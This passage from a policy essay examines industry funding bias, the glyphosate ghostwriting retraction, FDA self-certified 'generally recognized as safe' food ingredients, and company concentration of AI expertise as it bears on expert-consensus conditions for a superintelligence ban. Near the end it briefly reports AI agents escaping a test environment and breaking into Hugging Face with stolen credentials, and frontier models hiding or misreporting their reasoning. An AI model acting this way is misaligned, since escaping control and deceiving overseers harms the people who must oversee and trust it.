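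More recent trials follow a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general, because people tend to cite successes.

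In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, who later worked on the Cochrane review, studied review articles on passive smoking. Reviews are useful for detecting a funding effect because their authors all have access to the same published studies, so if they disagree, they have selected or weighed those studies differently. In their summary of the tobacco evidence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industry-funded scientists were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer.

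*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a review of reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and weight, found the same thing on a small scale. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry reported favourable results, against one of 23 without industry sponsorship. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The standard checks for bias would not have singled out the sponsored reviews, since most of the others also had a high risk of bias.

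Not every field has a clear funding effect. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery. Five found an association between sponsorship and positive results, and six did not. Only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. So it would be a mistake to apply the Cochrane ratios to a field that nobody has measured, such as AI safety, where companies also pay for much of the research.

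### The glyphosate review

Glyphosate is a weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of its safety under the names of three scientists from outside the company, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use.

In 2017, a lawsuit over whether glyphosate had caused people's non-Hodgkin's lymphoma made internal Monsanto emails public. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). In other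 emails, employees praised one another for their work on the review, including "writing" it.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship", according to Undark (2026). The review's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their help. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Still, the employee had no obvious reason to invent the precedent in a private email to colleagues, and readers would not have learned from the acknowledgements that Monsanto staff had drafted the text.

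Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral candidate in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, traced what happened to the review afterwards and summarised their findings in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025). The review was in the top 0.1% of academic papers on glyphosate by citations, and most papers that cited it didn't mention its origins. A Canadian Forest Service publication used it in 2011 to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer. Public health agencies in the United States and New Zealand continued to cite it without caveats after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it, partly on the grounds that the journal had never retracted the paper.

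Kaurov and Oreskes's evidence shows how widely the review spread, but not that any regulator would have decided differently without it. They also studied only one paper. Kaurov told AgFunderNews (*Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*) that they were interested in ghostwriting as a phenomenon and that this was "just a random paper".

A 2017 analysis that Kaurov and Oreskes cite found that 96% of the journal's papers on tobacco or nicotine between January 2013 and June 2015 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry, and that none reached a negative conclusion. The journal has since changed editors and stopped considering work that tobacco companies support.

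In July 2025 Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, said he had received no earlier complaints about the paper. He investigated for a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November, eight years after the emails became public and 25 years after the review came out. Besides the apparent ghostwriting, van den Berg objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to him.

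In 2026, 66 researchers called for the retraction to be reversed. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Williams, Kroes and Munro could not have obtained them, and they disclosed this in the review. Later assessors who had access to the studies reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its own assessment.

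These are serious points, but part of their support is weaker than it looks. Borgert and colleagues rely on a 2015 review led by the toxicologist Helmut Greim, who is one of the 66. The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). The email about the 2000 review had proposed Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible named authors of the new paper. Kirkland denies that his paper was ghostwritten, a co-author of Greim's stands by the work, and Bayer points out that Greim's paper listed a Monsanto employee as an author. Taylor & Francis had not announced a finding when Retraction Watch reported the investigation in June 2026.

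Both sides have interests. Ten of the 66 disclosed employment, consulting or roles in legal or regulatory proceedings connected with glyphosate. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in asking for the further retractions, has been an expert witness for people suing over it. Borgert and colleagues also object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. If funding is a reason to look harder at Monsanto's papers, it is also a reason to look harder at that study, but who paid for the study doesn't change the contents of the emails.

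### Better bets, better trials and biased papers that are right

Sponsors may choose to test products that are more likely to succeed. A drug company has good reason to abandon a weak product before paying for an expensive trial, so sponsored trials should succeed more often even without bias. This selection could account for a good part of the 1.27 ratio, and the Cochrane comparison can't separate it from bias. It explains other findings less well. Conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others, by a ratio of 0.83, and testing a promising drug doesn't give researchers a reason to draw conclusions their data don't support. Selection also doesn't explain the gap between reviews of passive smoking or of sweeteners, because the reviewers in each case were judging the same product.

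Better trials don't seem to explain the gap, even though companies have more money and experience than most universities and regulators inspect their work. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how sponsored and other studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But good blinding usually makes a treatment look less effective, because it removes the influence of people's hopes, so it should have narrowed the gap.

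The standard checks don't cover choices such as what to ask and what to measure. A perfectly blinded trial that counted irregular heartbeats would have passed every check and still supported the use of a lethal drug. Bero told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tools for assessing bias took industry sponsorship into account. A consensus panel that scores studies only on how well researchers carried them out could miss most of what a sponsor can influence.

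A biased paper may still be right, which critics of industry sometimes forget. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, half of the systems that pass the lenient test are safe. Learning that a test was lenient is a reason to give a pass less weight, but not to treat it as evidence of danger. Similarly, a reader who discards the 2000 review should rely on the rest of the evidence on glyphosate, and experts disagree about what conclusion it supports. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer when he retracted the review.

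If EFSA is right that the review made no difference to its assessment, then Monsanto's ghostwriting did not capture EFSA, however improper it was. But the regulators' agreement is less independent than the number of agencies suggests. According to Borgert and colleagues, later assessors could see long-term animal studies that were unavailable for the 2000 review. Those studies belonged to other companies with an interest in glyphosate, and any error in the studies' design would carry over to every agency that relied on them.

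## A consensus condition already in law: food ingredients "generally recognized as safe"

Food companies that choose their own safety panels do so under a consensus condition that the US Congress wrote in 1958. The Food Additives Amendment of that year prohibited new additives until the FDA approved them, but exempted any substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) among "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to judge it. Expert agreement therefore lets a manufacturer skip FDA approval. According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, legislators had salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar in mind for the exemption.

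The FDA's regulation on the exemption, 21 CFR 170.30, requires "common knowledge throughout the scientific community" that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm from the intended use. A substance that people ate before 1958 can qualify through long experience of eating it. A newer one needs scientific evidence, which is ordinarily published, and unpublished studies can only corroborate that evidence. The FDA restated the criteria in a 2016 final rule. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Rule on Food Ingredients* explains that, under the rule, the evidence must meet the same safety standard as the evidence for an approved additive. The rule does not set a percentage of experts who must agree, require unanimity, or specify who determines whether the experts agree.

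### How a company can meet the condition by itself

Since 1958, manufacturers have been free to conclude for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, according to HHS, the US health department. The FDA used to check more of these conclusions. In the late 1960s, researchers found that cyclamate, a sweetener on the GRAS list, caused cancer in rodents. The agency banned it, and President Nixon ordered a review of the whole list. In the early 1970s, the FDA also began to accept voluntary petitions and sought public comment on them before affirming or denying that a substance was GRAS. In 1997, citing limited staff, it proposed to replace the petitions with voluntary notices that it would review internally, as *Secret Ingredients* recounts. It ran the new system for 19 years without finalizing the proposal, until a lawsuit by the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, pushed it to issue the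 2016 rule.

A company that sends a notice hopes the FDA will reply with a letter saying it has no questions. The FDA adds in that letter that it has not made its own determination, so even this reply isn't a finding of safety. If the review is going badly, the company can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice and may still sell the ingredient. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for the non-profit Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) note that the FDA itself describes substances regularly entering the market after such withdrawals.

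Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, looked at who made the safety judgement in all 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made it in 101 cases, and an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer made it in 60. In the other 290, an expert panel picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made it. No company used a standing panel chosen by a third party.

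The panels had three or four members on average. Ten people held 433 of the 1,004 seats, and one of them sat on 128 panels. At least one of the ten sat on more than three-quarters of the panels. An industry reply in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* defended the most frequent panellist as a distinguished toxicologist whose involvement the critics should welcome. That may be fair. Neltner and colleagues concede that regular panellists may know the procedures best, and they did not assess whether any particular decision was wrong. They doubt that experts are scarce, partly because a professional institute has certified 1,200 food scientists. But a certificate in food science doesn't make someone a toxicologist, so the pool of qualified panellists could be much smaller.

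The choice of panel can matter even if every member is honest. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that one expert in five mistakenly considers an unsafe product safe. Three experts drawn at random would all approve it less than 1% of the time. But 216 people served on the panels in the study, and if a fifth of such a group held the mistaken view, a company that knew their opinions would have 43 candidates for three seats. Even without knowing their opinions, a company could convene several panels and not disclose the ones that objected. The FDA could not tell from the notices it receives whether anyone has done this.

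The notices probably show the system at its best, since these companies chose to let the FDA review their determinations. Neltner and colleagues cite an estimate that manufacturers had cleared about 1,000 further substances without telling the agency. The FDA now puts the number at 1,000 or more, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). A secret determination is hard to reconcile with a test of common knowledge. Outsiders who don't know that a company's panel met can't check the company's defence, which would be that the underlying studies are public and the panel merely reported what informed scientists already think.

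The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the arrangement in 2010. It recommended that the FDA require basic information about every determination and minimise conflicts of interest among the people who make them. The FDA asked for public comments on how to keep panels independent, but the 2016 rule kept notification voluntary and left companies to choose their panels. Ten years after the first study, Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023) reported in *Out of balance* that the conflicts persist.

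### How a dispute among experts defeats the exemption

The same words are much harder to satisfy when the government takes a company to court. Most of the decisions concern drugs, because a drug is also exempt from approval if experts generally recognise it as safe and effective. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court held that general recognition of a drug's effectiveness requires expert consensus based on the kind of controlled studies the FDA requires for approval, and that doctors' confidence in the drug is not enough. A company can therefore lose because nobody has done the studies, even if no expert speaks against its product.

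In *Premo Pharmaceutical Laboratories v. United States* (1980), a federal appeals court reversed a trial win for the maker of a generic diabetes drug. The court held that either a genuine dispute among qualified experts or their general unfamiliarity with the product was enough to defeat general recognition. Under this approach, a judge doesn't have to decide which experts are right. If the disagreement is real, the company loses and must seek approval in the ordinary way.

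Courts have not fixed how much expert dissent is enough to defeat general recognition. Another appeals court, ruling on medicated animal feeds in the *Coli-Trol 80* case (1975), accepted that general recognition need not be unanimous, so a lone eccentric should not be able to block a product. But a court hears from a few witnesses on each side and doesn't survey the field. Two or three well-qualified dissenters who can point to a gap in the evidence might therefore be enough, even if hundreds of their colleagues would disagree. In the forcing-and-blocking model, that would mean a threshold close to 100%.

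A rival company might be tempted to supply experts who dispute an ingredient's safety. Using them to block the ingredient would be harder than the case law suggests, because private parties generally can't sue to enforce the food and drug act. They have to persuade the FDA to act, and it seldom investigates on its own initiative. Neltner and colleagues found one occasion in 15 years when it asked companies for safety determinations they had not submitted. That was in 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, when it asked four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None of them had. The FDA had affirmed caffeine as GRAS in cola, but the exemption covers a substance only in a particular use. The agency told all four to stop, and they appear to have done so.

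Experts can also stop agreeing that an ingredient is safe. In 2015 the FDA determined that there was no longer a consensus among experts that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were safe. Studies linking trans fat to heart disease had been accumulating since the early 1990s. Manufacturers kept using the oils while this evidence grew because an ingredient sold under the exemption usually stays on the market until the FDA acts.

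If an ingredient loses the exemption, its manufacturer can still petition the FDA to approve it as a food additive. The agency then judges the evidence itself and doesn't need a consensus in the wider field. Blocking consensus on an ingredient therefore sends it to a slower procedure. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions no such second route.

### Speed, scarce staff and missing records

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (Final Rule)* (2016) defends the system by comparing it with the old procedure, in which every petition needed a formal rulemaking that took so long that firms had little reason to take part. A quick voluntary notice gives the agency at least some information about ingredients that companies could lawfully sell without telling it anything. The review of the original list covered only a little over 400 substances, and an estimated 10,000 are now allowed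 in food. Requiring full approval for all of them would either take many more staff or delay harmless ingredients for years.

Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked* that industry officials also say their internal reviews are as rigorous as the FDA's. Companies do have reasons to be careful, since they can lose customers and lawsuits if they poison people. Few disasters are known for a system that covers so many substances. The FDA's recent examples of unsafe or unlawful uses are stevia leaf extracts, caffeinated alcohol, the cannabis compound delta-8 THC, the herb ashwagandha and tara flour, an ingredient in a lentil dish that hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating in 2022.

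Critics answer that nobody has kept the records that would show most of the harm. The FDA learned of its examples after the products were on sale or people had become ill. Tara flour was easier to catch because its victims became ill soon after eating the same dish. An additive that slightly raised the risk of heart disease over 20 years would produce no such cluster, and researchers could hardly look for its effects without knowing which foods contained it. The short list is decent evidence that GRAS ingredients rarely cause sudden, severe illness, but it is weak evidence about slow harms like those of trans fat.

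### Where the reform stands in December 2026

On 10 March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore making companies report their GRAS conclusions, according to NCC Washington Report (2026). The agency published a proposed rule on 11 August 2026, and the public can comment until 9 December. If the FDA adopts the rule as proposed, it will take effect 60 days after the final version appears, and full notices will become mandatory 18 months after that.

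The proposed rule would require a company to send the FDA its evidence for any new ingredient or use that it considers GRAS, with exceptions such as uses the agency has already reviewed. The company could start selling without waiting for an answer. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) notes that the FDA says it has no power to require advance approval. The agency also does not treat a failure to notify as making the food unlawful, and would only consider it as a factor in deciding which substances to review first.

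For ingredients already on the market, companies could file a short form giving the name, the uses and proof of earlier sale, but no safety evidence. Ronholm and Hansen argue that this would encourage companies to rush products out before the deadline, that companies could ignore the requirement at little risk, and that they could keep unpublished safety data from the public. Their criticism of the enforcement is hard to answer. Still, a public list of names and uses would let outside toxicologists see what companies are putting in food. Some of them may disagree with a company's panel, which they often can't do now because they don't know about its decision.

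The FDA may struggle to review the notices it receives. Heidi Overton, the nominee to lead the agency, said it needs more resources to carry out mandatory notification (Zimmerman, 2026, *RFK Jr's food policy priorities need more resources to implement*). Food Safety Magazine (2026) questions whether the agency has the legal authority for the rule. Kennedy has asked Congress for further powers, and members have introduced several reform bills. New York's legislature has gone further than the FDA by passing a bill that would make manufacturers disclose safety data for existing ingredients. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that supports it.

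At an FDA webinar in October, officials stressed that the proposal preserves the exemption from advance approval (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). The company itself would still conclude that its ingredient is generally recognized as safe, with advisers it chooses.

### What happens when the law doesn't say who picks

In 1958 Congress specified the experts' qualifications but not who would select them. In practice the manufacturer did, because it needed the finding first and could not sell a new ingredient without either the exemption or an approval. The FDA can bring its own experts, but only after it has learned of the ingredient and decided to spend money on a dispute. How much agreement is needed therefore depends on who is judging it. A manufacturer needs only the agreement of three or four people it has hired, or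 of one employee, but in court a few credible dissenters may outweigh them.

A superintelligence law that asked only for "broad scientific consensus" would leave the same gap. The same condition could lift the ban or keep it in place, depending on who decided whether it was met. If developers could certify the consensus themselves, they would need only a small panel of researchers who sincerely believed that their methods worked, and the poll of AI researchers described earlier suggests that opinion is divided enough for them to find one. A regulator could contest the finding later, as the FDA did with caffeinated alcohol, but that helps only if someone can still withdraw the product. If a court decided instead and applied the *Premo* test, any serious dispute in the field would keep the ban in place.

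## How far AI expertise is concentrated in the companies that build it

A developer that could certify a consensus by itself could draw most of its panel from its own staff. This concentration of expertise is the basis of one argument for distrusting almost any consensus of AI experts. The first premise is that most people who can judge frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) work for the companies that build it or depend on them for money, models or computing power. The second is that their position affects what they say, or what they are free to say. If both are true, their agreement that a system is safe is weak evidence that it is. The argument fails if enough qualified experts work elsewhere, or if company employees speak as freely as anyone else.

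### Where the experts work

Companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities working alone made one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the exact share is only approximate. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that industry's share of large AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

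In 2011, new AI PhDs split almost evenly between industry and academia, but by 2022 industry took 70.7% and academia 20.0%, according to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026). The trend has since turned in the United States and Canada, where companies hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while universities went from 79 to 145, according to the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report* (2026). Government, which would need its own experts to judge the technology, hired nine.

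A count of papers gives nearly the opposite picture from a count of models.

| Measure | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | about 92% | about 1% |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs, US and Canada, 2024 | about 63% | about 32% |
| AI papers, 2024 | about 11% | about 68% |

Companies produced six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 19 two years earlier. They still build almost every important model, so they have probably stopped publishing much of what they learn rather than become worse at research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also found that the share of company-affiliated papers at five AI conferences is falling, and suggests that the remaining ones may be essentially academic work by people with academic backgrounds.

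Computing power is concentrated too, though less than the models are. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies rent much of it out. The five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of the total, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Little of the rest seems to go to people who might check the developers' claims. Epoch thinks it probably goes to smaller AI companies, people running freely downloadable models, and uses such as image generation and content recommendation.

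The US government lends computing power to academics through a pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). However, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems.

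Challenging a developer's results takes less computing power than reproducing them, because a small team can test a finished model with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it, if the developer gives the team access. Access therefore limits such tests more than hardware does. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that only developers hold the logs of how people use their models, the reports of safety incidents and the results of internal evaluations.

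Outsiders know least about the models that matter most for superintelligence. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A professor who knows everything the public models can reveal may still be judging an older technology than the one in question.

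### Experts who depend on developers without working for them

Companies directly fund less academic AI research than the argument implies. Large technology companies funded about 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), and public bodies and non-profits provided most of the support. The companies' true share may be somewhat higher, since authors don't always declare such funding. In the related field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found disclosed industry ties in 20% of papers, as well as ties that authors had not disclosed.

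Academics depend more on companies' tools. Aitken and colleagues examined 100 papers from a leading conference on language processing in 2022. Of the 50 papers with only academic or government authors, 43 used a pretrained model, and companies had produced nearly all such models. They add that such reliance isn't proof of capture.

Researchers' reliance on a company's tool matters if the company can take it away. A microscope's maker can't switch it off after a biologist buys it, and a developer can't switch off an AI model that a researcher has downloaded. But developers offered 45 of the notable models of 2025 only as an online service, and a researcher who studies one of those needs the company to keep her account open. Even if the company never threatens her, she may hesitate to publish something it would strongly dislike.

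Specialists in AI safety are a much smaller group, and more of them work outside the developers than the figures on models suggest. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy. A commenter on the analysis noted that the count includes Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. It also probably includes some people whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on safety at the AI companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Both estimates are rough, but together they suggest that most safety specialists don't work for a frontier developer, although many depend on charitable funders instead.

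AI companies employ most of the people who have examined the strongest models, but not most AI researchers, and perhaps not even most safety specialists. The law's definition of an expert would therefore determine how much company employees influence the consensus. A government that surveyed everyone who publishes on AI would hear mainly from academics, while one that accepted only people with first-hand experience of frontier systems would hear mainly from employees.

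### What employment does to an expert's answer

AI companies pay well, and the best-known researchers can set their own terms. In late 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers "enormous compensation packages" to join Meta, according to Epoch AI. Much of a senior researcher's pay usually comes as shares, whose value depends on whether the company can sell what it builds. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, and the company had a market value of roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

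An expert's shares in an AI company give her a stronger incentive to call its systems safe when fewer other people are answering. Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $2 million and expects to lose half of that if experts declare her company's next system unsafe. On a small panel, where she might have a one-in-ten chance of casting the deciding vote, answering "unsafe" would cost her $100,000 on average. In a survey of several thousand scientists, her answer would almost never decide the result, so it would cost her almost nothing. Share ownership is therefore a good reason to exclude employees from small panels, but not from large surveys.

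Shares can also make an employee more careful, because a disaster could wipe out the company's value and because someone who has already sold can afford to resign. The first reason is weaker if the danger is remote or the employee expects to sell before a disaster happens.

Other pressures affect even employees whose votes wouldn't decide the outcome. An employee may worry about a promotion, or about colleagues who would have to abandon years of work. People who come to see the work as reckless can also quit, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, and a survey of current staff then misses them. This would be another case of industrial selection, with employees removing themselves from the pool, and it could skew the survey even if everyone who remained answered sincerely.

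Confidentiality, by contrast, keeps people quiet whatever they believe. Scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval before they publish, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. They recall that Google dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models, though Google maintained that she had resigned. They also describe documents that four Meta employees gave to the US Congress. The four alleged that Meta had deleted evidence of risks that its virtual-reality products posed to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children. Meta said that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is right, even researchers who were free to speak would have had less evidence to disclose.

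A company can also ask departing staff to promise never to criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers contained such a promise, and that people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the term and released most former employees from it. While the term was in force, former employees were less independent than they looked, and outsiders could not tell who had signed because signers also promised not to reveal the agreement.

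Companies have legitimate reasons for confidentiality. A rival could copy a training method, and a criminal could use details of an unfixed weakness. But confidentiality rules also make it hard for outsiders to judge a dispute about those rules, as happened at OpenAI in October 2026.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK reported the dismissals on 2 October in *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), and OpenAI made a statement a week later. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

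OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had mishandled.

Korbak's account relates to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and it published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to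 monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher who thinks an outside investigator needs to know something may share more than the rules permit, and the company may then enforce a real rule that he broke. Settling the matter would require the information itself and a record of whether OpenAI has punished similar breaches unrelated to safety, but neither is public.

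The effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissals had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Their fear doesn't show that this happened, and they had an interest in the dispute. Still, an OpenAI employee deciding how frankly to answer an evaluator knows that three people lost their jobs but doesn't know exactly what was permitted, so the safest course is to say less. If employees reason that way, METR will learn less from its next investigation, even if OpenAI never meant to discourage anyone.

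### Employees and executives who warn about their own products

Employees of the AI companies still voice concerns, however. Less than seven weeks after OpenAI's statement, Mills reported the views of more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

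Several employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Executives have also warned about AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei called AI a possible risk to humanity if people manage it poorly, and that Altman told the council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Both asked governments to set safeguards. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the world could not ignore them "because they are right". Michael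 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.

These warnings suggest that people who depend on AI companies can say that AI is dangerous. Some of them may still keep their doubts private, and if so, an insider's warning deserves much more weight than an insider's reassurance.

Suppose insiders judge as accurately as the honest experts described earlier, of whom 95% recognise a safe technology and 20% mistake an unsafe one for safe, but half of the insiders who privately think a technology is unsafe say "safe" to protect their jobs. Then 60% of insiders will call an unsafe technology safe, and 97.5% will call a safe one safe. For someone who starts with even odds, a single insider's "safe" raises the probability that the technology is safe to only 62%, compared with 83% if everyone spoke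 freely. The pressure halves the number of warnings, but a single "unsafe" still raises the probability of danger to 94%, the same as without the pressure.

### Warnings that serve the company

The calculation assumes that nobody gains from saying "unsafe", which critics of the AI companies doubt. A company may impress investors by calling its product dangerously powerful. It may also hope for rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow. And if something does go wrong, its executives can say that they asked for help. Even a modest number of self-serving warnings would make sincere ones considerably weaker evidence. If one in ten of the insiders who would otherwise have said "safe" gave a warning for reasons like these, the probability of danger after a single warning would fall from 94% to 79%.

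This suspicion fits the executives better than their staff. A chief executive risks little by asking the Security Council for safeguards, especially when the American government doesn't want to provide them, and both companies have kept building AI. Amodei's request for common testing standards might also suit a large developer, which can spread the cost of tests over more sales than a small one can. But he and Altman also asked the world to ensure that no single company or country ends up with the power of AI, which is not an obvious way to lobby for a monopoly. Their speeches may be sincere, but they give an outsider little evidence either way, because a calculating executive could have given the same ones.

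The employees who spoke to Mills had more to lose. They were saying that their employers' most valuable models might never be fit to sell, and the story appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Anonymity protected them, but the dismissals at OpenAI show that speaking to outsiders is risky. A self-interested motive is still possible. Some insiders would prefer to keep frontier models inside the companies and sell access only through particular products, which would leave the companies with the most powerful systems in the world and fewer outsiders able to inspect them. But other insiders demand that training stop altogether, and it is hard to see how that would benefit the companies commercially.

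All these warnings were made under laws that let companies develop superintelligence. An employee who calls a model unsafe today embarrasses the company but doesn't stop its work. If superintelligence were banned until experts agreed to lift the ban, the same answer could keep the company's main product illegal for years. The company would then have a much stronger reason to care how its staff answered, so they may stop speaking as frankly as they do now, even though the law would depend on their frankness.

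### Who would be left without the insiders

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to exclude the people who have it. A food company's toxicologist can step aside because other toxicologists can read the same studies and repeat the animal tests if they doubt the results. But outside experts can't repeat a test on an AI model that only its developer has.

If a government excludes everyone who works for a frontier developer, holds its shares or takes its money, academics remain, but most of them know only the public models. Former employees who have sold their shares also remain, but their knowledge goes out of date within months and confidentiality agreements may still bind them. Evaluators such as METR have seen some of the evidence because a company invited them in, and it might not invite them again after a harsh report. The exclusion would also remove the people whose warnings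 are outsiders' best evidence of danger.

An expert who declines to judge in effect votes for the existing law. Suppose 40 experts remain, of whom five have tested the model, and the other 35 honestly decline to judge something they haven't examined. At most 12.5% can then answer "safe", so a ban would stay in place however safe the model is. If the law instead permits the model unless experts agree it is dangerous, the developer could carry on however dangerous it is. In both cases the outcome depends on how many experts have examined the model, which the developer controls.

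Insiders who slant their answers under pressure would still be more useful than outsiders with no access to the technology. The insiders in the example call a safe technology safe far more often than they call an unsafe one safe, so a government with a rough idea of how strong the pressure was could learn something from their answers. The outsiders would answer the same way whether the technology was safe or not.

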